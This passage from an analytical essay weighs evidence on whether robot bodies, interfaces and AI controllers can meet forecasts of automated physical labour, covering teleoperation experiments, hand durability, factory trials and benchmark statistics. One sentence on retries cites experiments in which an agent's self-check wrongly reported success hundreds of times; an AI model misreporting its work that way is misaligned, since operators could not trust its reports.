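| Desk work requires the skills that robot control needs | Plausible for spatial reasoning and learning, weak for real-time control | An AI does nearly all desk jobs at competitive cost but can't learn to run a robot that people master in a few months |
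| A machine under competent control can do skilled work | Established for the jobs people have done remotely, contested at human speed and cost | Practised operators with good equipment fail at most of a broad list of manual tasks |
| An AI can supply the fast control by writing or training it | Shown for some still or repetitive tasks, contested for fast-changing contact | Success on contact-heavy tasks stops rising despite better models and ample practice, on robots that people can operate well |
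| Desk skill and robot skill share a common cause | Contested, with mixed evidence | Models improve greatly at desk work for several years while their success on new robot tasks stays flat |
| AI researchers would quickly solve robotics | Untested at the level the scenarios assume | AIs take over AI research, and robot skill keeps improving only at its earlier pace |

Evidence on the common cause should come soonest, because it only requires running each new model on the same robots and on tasks it hasn't practised. The claim about AI researchers can't be tested until AIs have taken over the research. If that happens at Kokotajlo's median date, about three years will remain before the forecasts for the early 2030s can start to be checked.

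## Checking whether robot bodies are good enough

A robot that drops a cup may have a poor controller or a poor hand. Forecasters need to know which, because better AI would fix only the controller. Researchers can often find out by timing the same task done in three ways: by a person with bare hands, by a skilled operator controlling a robot, and by an AI controlling the same robot.

The difference in performance between a person working with bare hands and a person operating the robot comes from the robot's body and the interface, meaning the headset, gloves or levers the operator uses to sense and move. If the operator and the AI get the same cameras and sensors, the difference between them comes mainly from control. If the operator does a task well, the body is good enough for that task, and the AI's failures at it are failures of control. If the operator does badly, the cause may be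 the body or a clumsy interface.

### Folding a towel three ways

In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared bare hands with several interfaces for controlling the same pair of robot arms. One task was to fold a small cotton towel into a square and put it in a set place, using two-finger grippers. Each method got forty attempts. The times in the table cover only successful attempts, so the last column adds the time lost to failures, assuming a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.

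| Method | Mean time | Successes in 40 | Time per good fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 22 s | 40 | 22 s |
| Robot, virtual-reality interface | 234 s | 31 | 302 s |
| Robot, leader arms with guidance | 157 s | 39 | 161 s |

Operating the robot through virtual reality adds 280 seconds per towel. Switching to leader arms, which are small copies of the robot's arms that the operator moves by hand, removes 141 of those seconds without any change to the robot. The robot's body therefore accounts for at most the remaining 139 seconds, and probably less, because leader arms are an imperfect interface too.

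The guidance came from a neural network that had learned from past attempts and pushed back on the leader arms when a failure looked likely. This means the operator had some help from AI, which makes the comparison between human and AI control less clear but doesn't matter for judging the body, because the same grippers folded the towel either way.

The experiment did not test an AI working alone, so the AI times here are hypothetical. If an AI needed 400 seconds per good fold, the 239-second gap between it and the guided operator would be due to control. If it needed only 100 seconds, it would beat the operator, and the most that the body could account for would fall to 78 seconds. *RL-100* (2025) reports a case of an AI beating human operators. After practising on a real robot, the AI completed a block-pushing task 20 times in the same period that the expert who supplied its training examples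 completed it 17 times and beginners 13 times. The operator's score is therefore a minimum for what the body can do, and a better controller can exceed it.

Across all ten tasks in the towel experiment, operators using the guided arms succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts, compared with 397 for bare hands, but took about six times as long. This evidence suggests that the robot's body is nearly good enough to meet a forecast about success rates on household tasks, but it gives little support to a forecast that robots will also work at human speed.

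### How much the interface can hide

The effect of the interface can be much larger with many-fingered hands. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had operators use a 22-jointed robot hand for seven tasks, such as turning a screwdriver or replacing a light bulb. When software copied their finger movements directly, operators succeeded in 5.7% of attempts. With a second interface, they showed where the fingertips and the object should go, a controller trained in simulation worked out the contacts, and success rose to 75.2%. Both interfaces used the same hand, so the hand does not explain the low success rate of the first. The second interface is still a long way from a factory product, because it needs a motion-capture system and a separately trained controller for each object.

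A delay in the robot's response can ruin a test. In *DexDirect* (2026), people used three interfaces for equal periods and recorded 481, 151 and 28 successful demonstrations. With the worst interface, people never succeeded at typing, partly because the robot responded too late for a quick press and release.

Missing touch has a similar effect. *The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) used a simple robot with one finger. Participants first did each task with their own finger strapped to the robot's, which kept the movements comparable. When they operated it remotely, they always felt the overall force on the robot's finger. Adding a display of 32 tiny inflatable domes, which reproduced the pattern of contact on the operator's fingertip, cut the time to find and press one of two hidden buttons by 46% and the time to roll a peg by 33%. An AI trained on the peg recordings made with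 the display needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, while one trained on recordings made without it needed 19. Because many AIs learn from operators' recordings, a bad interface can worsen the AI's results as well as the operator's.

Sometimes a robot's body does limit its performance, and measurements can show this. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compared people aiming an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a robot. The robot took about three times as long. Its path was 0.79 times the length of the manual path, but its average speed was only a quarter of the hand's, which roughly accounts for the difference in time (0.79 / 0.25 ≈ 3.2). The robot's joints turned at no more than 1.5 degrees a second because they lost the necessary accuracy above that speed, while hands reached 14.4. A better controller could not have made those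 joints faster. However, the controls also lowered the average speed, since commands to rotate the instrument reached the robot for only 38% of the session.

### Brooks on touch and falling

Rodney Brooks makes the best known case that today's humanoid bodies fall short. He began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands of robots to factories. *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers put the raw signal into a form suited to learning. Brooks says they could do this because people had long been recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing for other people to use. "We do not have such a tradition for touch data," he writes. Companies that train humanoids on video of human hands therefore leave out much of what the hands are doing.

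Brooks supports this with research on human touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors sensitive to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and muscles and tendons also sense force. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops matches and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that humanoids will need better touch sensing than anyone has yet built, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

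The argument combines a claim about data with a claim about hardware. The claim about data has better evidence, since video plainly doesn't record forces. The match video shows that touch matters a great deal to someone who has relied on it all her life, but she did light the match, and she had no time to learn another method. A reader of the essay raised the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is still far from what factory work or nursing demands, and that people can reach into a bag they can't see into and pull out the right object. This is a fair answer to forecasts that robots will replace workers in every manual job. For a forecast about particular jobs, its relevance depends on how many of them require workers to handle objects they can't see.

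Brooks also worries about falls. A humanoid keeps its balance by driving powerful motors hard, and if it falls anyway, its stiff metal legs may be moving fast when they hit someone. Large humanoids are more dangerous than small ones, which seem harmless. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so the energy of its fall is about sixteen times as great. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

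This limits where humanoids can work rather than what they can do. One commenter, apparently from the company that makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories already accept robots separated from workers by a barrier, and described a 24-month plan for a version that could safely leave its enclosure. Wheels and a heavy base would also remove much of the danger. The objection therefore applies most strongly to forecasts of legged robots working beside people, as on a building site or in a home.

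### Force control and finger joints

When a robot handles objects, it has to control how hard it pushes. A stiff arm moves to the position it is given, so if a bolt is a millimetre out of place, the arm forces it. A compliant arm gives way like a spring. In *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026), practised operators had more successful attempts at bolt-and-nut work, screwdriving and picking up cards with a controller that adjusts compliance than with stiff control. Both controllers ran on the same robot, so some weaknesses in force control that seem to lie in the robot's body are in its software.

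A softer arm doesn't always work better, though. In the pipe-insertion experiments of *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), making the arm more compliant cut one AI's success rate from 44% to 24%. Switching to a second AI for the difficult moments of contact raised it to 76%. Human operators also struggle with contact, even when using force-aware equipment. Novices in *DexTeleop-0* (2026) picked up a peg every time but inserted it in only 52% of 25 attempts.

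Robot hands have physical limits that software cannot remove. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) cites an inexpensive hand that can form all 33 grasps in a standard list but pushes with only 2.14 newtons at the fingertip, about the weight of a 220-gram object. Makers of some costlier hands advertise 15 to 20 newtons. A hand that can form every grasp can therefore still be too weak to push a connector fully into its socket.

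The number of joints matters when one hand must do two things at once. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a spray bottle, which some fingers have to hold while another pulls the trigger. According to Pei, expensive hands are converging on 20 to 22 independently driven joints. Xiaomi, which makes such a hand, studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 joints had 15–38% higher rates of stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15, and that going beyond 23 added little. The thumb remains a weak point. *Dexterous Teleoperation of 20-DoF ByteDexter Hand via Human Motion Retargeting* (2025) acknowledges that the thumb on its hand can't yet oppose the other fingers as a human thumb does.

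However, some evidence suggests that robot hands need not look human. Pei cites a review of 125 papers that found no benefit from human-like design for moving objects within the hand. This finding is compatible with Xiaomi's result, since a hand could have twenty joints in an arrangement no animal has.

### Batteries, breakdowns and repairs

Batteries limit humanoid robots less than their short running times suggest. *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) gives a running time of two to four hours, against industrial shifts of eight to twelve, though the article is a short news item and the range is rough. A robot that runs for three hours and then charges for an hour and a half is available two thirds of the time, or 5,840 hours a year, close to the 6,000 in the earlier cost example. A swappable battery would increase those hours, and a robot at a fixed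 workstation can use a cable. Battery life is a more serious problem for a robot that has to carry heavy loads across a site with nowhere to charge.

Wear is a bigger problem, especially in the hands. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026), an article by the Chinese journalist 彭 (Peng) about the short life of humanoid parts, quotes a manager at a robot company who said the hands it bought broke after lifting five-kilogram objects about fifty times. The hands' maker called this an isolated case and said the hands had lasted up to a million cycles in its own tests under load. A pair costs under 10,000 yuan, so each lift would cost up to 200 yuan by the customer's figure and about 0.01 yuan by the maker's. The two companies may have used different loads or definitions of failure.

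A warehouse-robot developer in the same article gives more typical figures of 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day for a robot and 300,000 to 500,000 grasps over the life of a leading hand, which would therefore last one to two months. *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？* (杨 (Yang), 2026) reports a similar lifetime for expensive hands with many joints and touch sensors, from a few weeks to two or three months of continuous industrial work. That estimate comes from the chairman of a company launching a hand whose tendons (the cords that pull the fingers) a technician can replace in three minutes at negligible cost. He has a reason to make other hands sound fragile, but his estimate agrees with the warehouse figures.

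Hands that wear out quickly can undo the cost advantage in the earlier example, where the robot itself cost about $5.60 an hour. Pei lists the 22-jointed Unitree hand at about $6,500. If each hand lasts two months, or 1,000 working hours, replacing a pair costs $13 an hour. That brings the total to $18.60 an hour, excluding electricity, technicians and supervision, compared with about $20 for an American labourer. If the hands lasted a year, replacing them would cost about $2.20 an hour. Making hands last longer could therefore matter more to the business case than a large fall in the price of the rest of the robot.

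Good figures on time between failures are scarce. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot maker Figure reports over 1,250 hours of operation with "minimal hardware failures" and says the forearm failed most often. It doesn't give the number of failures, so the time between them can't be calculated. *Physical AI* recommends a stricter record that counts human interventions per scheduled hour, includes stops and recovery in those hours, and keeps abandoned attempts in the success rate. A forecaster can reasonably treat any durability claim as weak until the company publishes a similar record that also states the robot's load.

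### The case that simple bodies suffice

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Binder considers how little hardware a capable mind needs. His example is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Amputees farm and weld with these hooks. Binder argues that robot hands are already better than split hooks, so a controller with human intelligence and plenty of patience should be able to do a great deal with them.

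The skilled work people do with prosthetic hooks is good evidence that such work doesn't always require a human-like hand. It doesn't establish that robots could do the work at a competitive speed, and it makes the hook look a little more capable than it is. Many users have a natural hand on the other side, and the pull of the cable on the shoulder gives them some sense of force. They can also choose jobs and tools that suit them. The example is much stronger support for a forecast of robots in many manual jobs than for a forecast of robots in all of them.

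Results with plain grippers support the same conclusion. In the towel experiment, guided operators using two-finger grippers succeeded in 158 of 160 attempts at four tasks, including uncapping a pen, pouring water without a spill and measuring a box with a tape measure. The warehouse developer whom Peng interviewed says that two-finger hands also have essentially no durability problem, but that they can't handle the full range of products in a warehouse that stocks a million kinds. His company chose three fingers as a compromise, partly because fewer fingers left room for sturdier motors and cables.

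Other sensors can provide some of the information that skin does. A wrist camera can show whether a part has slipped, and the current drawn by a motor rises when a finger meets resistance. Pei describes tendon-driven fingers that can estimate when they touch an object and how stiff it is, without using cameras or touch sensors. In another experiment, researchers cut the touch sensors on a robot hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. When a reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and other sensors as substitutes for touch, Brooks replied that he had no objection to those solutions, only to the plan to rely on ordinary cameras.

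Binder's last point is that machines needn't work with tools and benches designed for people. If an engineer can bolt a power tool to a robot's arm, the robot doesn't have to grip the tool and squeeze its trigger. This would avoid a problem that He Xiaopeng, the chairman of the carmaker Xpeng, described in 2025. *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (GMT8 Press, 2025) reports that he said humanoids wore out quickly when tightening screws in factory tests, and that one hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years. Xpeng makes humanoids itself, so he had little reason to exaggerate their problems.

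Brooks's own essay gives an example of redesign, in which online retailers adopted soft packaging while robot makers developed suction cups to lift it. The cups now handle such parcels better than any other method. But redesign takes time and money, and it means giving up the promise that a humanoid can take over a person's job without any other changes.

### Which limit binds in four jobs

Machine tending, which means loading parts into a machine and taking them out, requires relatively little dexterity because the parts are rigid and familiar and arrive in roughly the same place. Durability is the limit to check. In a trial at BMW's Spartanburg plant that BMW Group says lasted ten months, Figure's robots spent 1,250 hours positioning parts in the body shop. Even if a single robot did all of that work, it ran for only about a fifth of the 6,000-hour year in the cost example. The low total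 may reflect the plant's schedule more than breakdowns, but the trial doesn't show that the robot can withstand heavy use.

A robot's hand hardly matters for welding, because the torch can be fixed to the arm. The robot mainly has to hold the torch steady at the right distance, using cameras that still work despite glare and spatter. Existing arms are good enough for this in factories, which have used robot arms to weld for decades. On a building site, the robot also has to reach the joint, brace itself and often clamp two badly fitting pieces together before welding, so mobility and stability become the main limits.

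Brooks's argument is strongest for cable routing. A cable bends as the robot pulls it, catches on edges and often ends in a connector that the hand hides from the camera. The robot needs to feel whether the plug has met the socket or the rim, then push hard enough to seat it. In Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, the robot maker 1X claims that its new hand has human-level fine manipulation and can plug in a USB-C charger. Without success rates and times, this claim is a reason to run the three-way test on that hand, but it doesn't show how well the hand performs. Stiffer cables with guided connectors would make the job easier, but only in products redesigned to use them.

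Repair in a confined space places several demands on a robot at once. The arm must fit through the opening, but strong many-jointed hands often need bulky motors in the forearm. Figure attributes its forearm trouble partly to tight packaging and heat. Inside, the robot may have to find a bolt by touch and loosen it without damaging its surroundings. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes having a person control the robot in the hazardous area, with force feedback, when automation can't handle such work. A thin arm with a camera and a wrench at its tip would suit many of these repairs better than a humanoid. It would also be easier to pull out if it broke down inside, which matters where people can't safely go in.

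## Reading robot demonstrations, benchmarks and factory trials

A robot's body and software can each look good enough while the whole machine still fails at its job, so a forecaster also needs evidence about finished work. That evidence comes as videos, laboratory success rates, factory reports and scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers use to compare systems. Six questions are worth asking about any of it:

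- Was the robot autonomous, or did a person control it or give it hints?
- How fast did it work, and does the video run at normal speed?
- How many attempts did the testers make, and how many succeeded?
- Who chose the tasks, and did they choose before seeing the results?
- How often did a person step in, including to reset the scene?
- Were the place and the objects new to the robot?

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a popular demonstration in which Thijs Simonian of OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth painting was surprisingly good, and Simonian posted all five, so viewers could count the attempts. But Simonian chose the task, and painting suits a model that pauses for seconds between movements. Williams quotes Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, on the model's robot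 skills: "Currently it's not very useful."

Robots can be autonomous to different degrees. In RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a language model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly. Once the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot cleanly with both hands. No person touched the robot, but the person who wrote the hint did part of the task. The software between the model and the motors also matters. Anthropic found that language models older than GPT-6 mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. A score therefore measures the model together with the instructions, software and anything else the testers supplied.

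### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

One of the strongest recent results from a working factory comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind, Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik tried the model on Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, at plants in Hungary and Germany. The robots took loose metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line would need them. A second model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96% of the time and that the project is in its proof-of-concept phase.

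The trial does well on some of the six questions. The robots worked autonomously on working car production lines and did a task that a carmaker needs done. But Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the time per task or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The model also had extra training for this job. In 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says that it improved markedly after a few weeks of this training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line.

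A few weeks of preparation is reasonable for a job that will stay the same for years, but it is a bigger problem for forecasts that cover a whole economy. Xiaomi's study of robot hands covered 1,827 factory procedures. At three weeks each, one team would need 105 years to prepare a robot for all of them. The delay would be far shorter in practice, because many teams could work at once and similar procedures would share much of their training. Even so, the preparation time per job deserves as much attention as the success rate.

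### What 96% means over a shift

Suppose a robot handles one bracket a minute for eight hours, or 480 brackets a shift. At a 96% success rate, it fails about 19 times, or once every 25 minutes. Whether a factory can tolerate this depends on how much each failure costs. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, the robot takes up 38 minutes of that worker's shift. At $20 an hour, this adds only $1.60 to the robot's hourly cost, and one worker could look after twelve such robots. But if the robot puts the wrong bracket in a container and nobody notices, the bracket could stop the line or end up in a car, which would be much more expensive than two minutes of a worker's time.

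Failures also accumulate over a job with several steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 96% of the time and the failures are independent, the robot finishes 0.96^10 of its jobs, or about 66%. Real failures often come in groups, for example on a morning when the lighting is bad, so the same number of failed steps ruins fewer jobs. The share of finished jobs could range from 60%, if no job contains two failures, to 96%, if all ten steps always fail together. With independent failures, a robot needs to succeed at about 99.5% of steps to finish 95% of its ten-step jobs.

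Retrying makes a large difference. If the robot notices every failure and gets one more attempt with the same odds, its success rate per step rises from 96% to 99.84%. It then fails less than once a shift and finishes 98% of ten-step jobs. A retry only helps if the part is still within reach and the failure was due to chance, rather than to a lasting problem such as a bracket the hand can't hold. The robot also needs a reliable way to check its work. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an agent's check wrongly reported success hundreds of times. A success rate that already includes retries leaves much less room for improvement than one that counts only first attempts.

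Sorting brackets is one of the easier jobs for Gemini Robotics 2.5. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西 gives results for some of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
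| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are large gains, and several of the tasks involve cloth or ribbon, which robots have long handled poorly. But a robot that succeeds in folding trousers four times in ten is far from doing the job of a laundry worker. Google DeepMind summarises its results as an increase of 30% to 100% in success rates, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 40% would count as a 100% increase, which readers could easily mistake for a 100% success rate.

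Small changes to a task can affect a robot's success rate more than a new model does. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results for the version released in July. With the same five-fingered hands, that model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. Replacing a bulb requires both, so if the two are independent, the robot would succeed about 33% of the time. A video of the robot unscrewing a bulb would give a viewer little idea of this. The July model also scored 32% on a dustpan task, whereas the earlier model in the table scored zero. The two tests must have differed in the robot, the objects or the baseline model. Results for tasks with similar names are therefore a poor basis for measuring progress unless the same testers ran both tests under the same conditions.

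### How many attempts are enough

A success rate based on a few attempts can be far from the true rate. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. If Apollo 2 succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the interval would run from about 87% to 99%, which means between five and 65 failures in a shift of 480 brackets. If it succeeded in 480 of 500, the interval would be 94% to 97%, or 12 to 29 failures. The success rate is 96% in both cases, so anyone planning a production line would also need the number of attempts, which is missing for the Mercedes-Benz trial.

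A perfect record also leaves some uncertainty. If a robot's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A robot with no failures in 100 attempts could therefore have a failure rate of 3%, or about 14 failures in a 480-cycle shift. To support a claim of less than one failure per shift, it would need about 1,440 cycles, or three shifts, without a failure. That is a lot of work for a laboratory but easy for a factory trial that has been running for months.

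The same rule applies when every attempt fails. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), earlier AI models failed in all 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt in a test on real robots, before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. The rule puts the earlier models' average success rate below about 2%, but their failures were little evidence about how the next model would do. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat a long run of failures by older models as a sign that a task is out of reach.

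### A simulated humanoid with ten tasks

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model practises for five episodes and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes. Each scene has a different room, lighting and layout, and often the details of the task change too, such as which melody to play or which shelf to reach.

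GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Its overall score of 71.0 was higher than its success rate because a failed episode can still earn partial credit. Its 39 failures averaged about 26 points out of 100. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but a forecast about replacing workers should use the 61% success rate, because a robot that carries a box most of the way to the shelf is of little use to an employer.

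The 95% interval for 61 successes in 100 attempts is about 51% to 70%. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore probably real, but the gap between 43 and 41 could easily be due to chance.

However, this calculation wrongly treats the 100 episodes as independent. All ten episodes of a task start from the same notes, so one misleading practice session could spoil all of them. The tasks also vary a lot in difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings, or walking to a goal, and these four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

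For predicting how GPT-6.2 Astra would do at other tasks of this kind, the test effectively provides only ten data points, one per task. The interval is therefore at least as wide as 35% to 87%. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that Artificial Analysis drew the ten tasks at random from all household and light industrial work.

The test may also underestimate what a prepared robot could do, since five episodes are far less practice than the few weeks of training before the Mercedes-Benz trial. On the other hand, it runs in simulation, where a dropped plate does no real damage and water and cloth behave only roughly as they do in reality.

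RoboColiseum, also a simulation, produced similar results with slightly older models. Language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four language models tested trailed the specialised model Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the four with 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%. A difference of 0.29 points would be meaningful only over a very large number of attempts, so the headline about one beating the other deserves little weight.

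In another RoboColiseum experiment, the testers stopped telling the model how far its movements had missed their targets. Its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and its average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.3. If each success rate came from ten attempts, the fall would amount to one extra failure. A report that gave only success rates would have left out the near doubling in time.

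### Real robots and outside testers

Tests by outsiders address the concern that a company will choose tasks its own robot does well. In Ember-0, a benchmark from the robot infrastructure company XDOF, AI models control two-armed robots on 16 manipulation tasks. These include pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl, and finding a marker pen hidden by another object. XDOF runs six workstations in parallel, makes 30 attempts at each task, and has people label the sub-steps, failed grasps and collisions.

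量子位 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, more than double GPT-6 Astra's 19.6% two months earlier. With 480 attempts, a simple 95% confidence interval is about 37% to 46%, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the improvement. Within about a week, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on the simulated humanoid and 41% on this test, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a list of the tasks.

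Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot benchmarks and reports speed and cost, which most benchmarks leave out. On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the top language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing, enough to pay an American labourer earning $20 an hour for nearly six hours.

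Most of that cost comes from failed attempts. Playground calculates that if the model completed nine in ten tasks it attempted, each completed task would take about three minutes and cost $12. Three minutes of the labourer's time costs $1, so the model would still be twelve times as expensive as a labourer working at the robot's speed. Better reliability alone wouldn't make the model competitive, though cheaper computing could.

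Playground also reports the share of tasks that the best AI completes at least 80% of the time, which had risen to 43% on five benchmarks by November 2026. A robot with an 80% success rate would fail 96 times in a shift of 480 cycles, though researchers often regard a task at that level as nearly solved. Playground puts the odds that GPT-6.2 Astra outscores an older robot model, π0, on the same benchmark at about 100 to 1. That doesn't mean it is a hundred times as reliable, because a model that succeeds 15% of the time will almost always outscore one that succeeds 10% of the time if the test is long enough.

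π0 comes from Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains AI models for many kinds of robot. Its models are common yardsticks in this field. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly topped the RoboDojo benchmark ahead of a later one, π0.5. Both models are more than a year old, so beating them doesn't show that a language model is better than the best specialised robot model available today.

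Tasks that an outsider chose because they looked hard give better evidence of what specialised models can do. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* interviews the designer of challenges meant to be beyond the robots of the time. He had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras and simple grippers, and he admits he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. This counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument about touch and shows that experts can be too pessimistic about particular tasks.

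But the designer explains that the robot learns each task from hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. The result therefore shows how quickly a good team can teach a robot a specified task. It doesn't show whether the robot could do a similar task that nobody had prepared it for. As with the Coffee Test, a single success also doesn't establish a success rate.

### Hours worked and robots shipped

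Factory trials last long enough to produce figures for hours of operation and finished output, which laboratories rarely can. In the best-known trial, at BMW, Figure's robots worked for 1,250 hours and contributed to 30,000 cars, or one every two and a half minutes. This production rate is good evidence that a humanoid can keep pace with one station on a car line. However, the robots did a single task with familiar parts, and "contributed to" covers any part of the work, however small.

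The number of cars also doesn't measure how much help the robots needed. Two factories could produce the same number of cars with the same robots, even if one has a technician beside each machine and the other has a technician who visits twice a week. The intervention rate measures this difference. If each robot needed one two-minute intervention an hour, a technician could look after up to thirty robots. At ten interventions an hour, the limit would be three, and the savings on labour would mostly disappear. The most useful figure a company could publish for judging whether humanoids are replacing workers is the number of interventions, alongside the hours and the output.

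Shipment counts are less direct evidence. They show that a company can build robots and find buyers, which matters for forecasts of production. But they count a robot in a university laboratory the same as one on an assembly line, and most humanoids so far have reportedly gone to laboratories and showrooms. They also include robots that companies buy to record training data, although people may control these robots all day.

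The gap between shipments and useful work can be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that manufacturers ship 10,000 humanoids and a fifth of them go to workplaces. If each of those 2,000 works 1,250 hours a year at half human speed, together they do 1.25 million hours of human work. That is the output of 625 full-time employees, or one for every sixteen robots shipped. The ratio could improve quickly without more shipments if more of the robots went to workplaces and worked longer hours. A forecast about labour should therefore use hours of useful work and treat shipments as at most an early sign.

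### How the tests compare with the scenarios' jobs

The team behind *AI 2040* has in mind robots that can reliably build and run power plants, chip factories and mines. The closest published results are some way from this:

| Work in the scenarios | Closest results | What those results leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Factory production | Sorting brackets at 96% on working lines; fitting parts onto a cart, 10 out of 10 in simulation | Switching between products, repairing machines, running for months |
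| Construction | Carrying a box to a shelf and walking to a goal in simulation | Heavy loads, rough ground, weather, work at height |
| Power plants | Screwing in a light bulb at 36% with the July model | Finding faults, working near high voltage, rare emergencies |
| Mining | None close | Dust, darkness, heavy machinery, unstable ground |

Mine conditions are a particular problem for current models. In RoboColiseum, all four language models did worse when the testers added noise to the camera images or partly blocked the lens. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell nearly four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5's, so the weakness varies a lot between models. A mine operator could also use other sensors, such as laser scanners, that cope better with dust than cameras.

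Mining and construction also involve a lot of work with large machines, and an AI that drives an excavator needs no hands. The lack of humanoid results in mines is therefore weaker evidence against automated mining than it might seem from the table. It is much stronger evidence against a forecast that humanoids will do the maintenance there, because repairs require varied manual work, which today's robots do worst.

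The work also differs in length. Parada (2026) introduced the July model in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* and presented it as an advance that the model's planner could handle tasks lasting several minutes, with hundreds of decisions. Replacing a pump in a power plant can take a day. A person doing it remembers which bolts are loose, notices that the new gasket is the wrong size, and sends for another. The Mercedes-Benz task repeats a short cycle, so running it for many hours would show that the robot is durable, but not that it can keep track of a long job and deal with problems along the way.

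Speed is also unresolved. In July, Parada wrote that the company was still working on precision and speed "to achieve human-level dexterity". Gemini Robotics 2.5 then worked 20% to 30% faster than the earlier models. A robot that previously worked at half human speed would now work at 60% to 65% of human speed, which is enough to change the cost of many jobs but still slower than a person.

More benchmarks like the current ones would help less than their number suggests, because testers choose tasks that fit on a table, take minutes and are easy to score. If a robot passed all of 200 tasks drawn at random from a full list of the physical work in an economy, then by the rule for perfect records, at most about 1.5% of that work would probably still be beyond it. The same result on tasks chosen for convenience would set no such limit, and the missing tasks could be the ones that still require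 people in the mine or the power plant. A forecaster would learn more about the scenarios from a test on even thirty jobs drawn at random from one real plant's work orders than from another hundred tabletop tasks.

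## Projecting robot skill into the early 2030s

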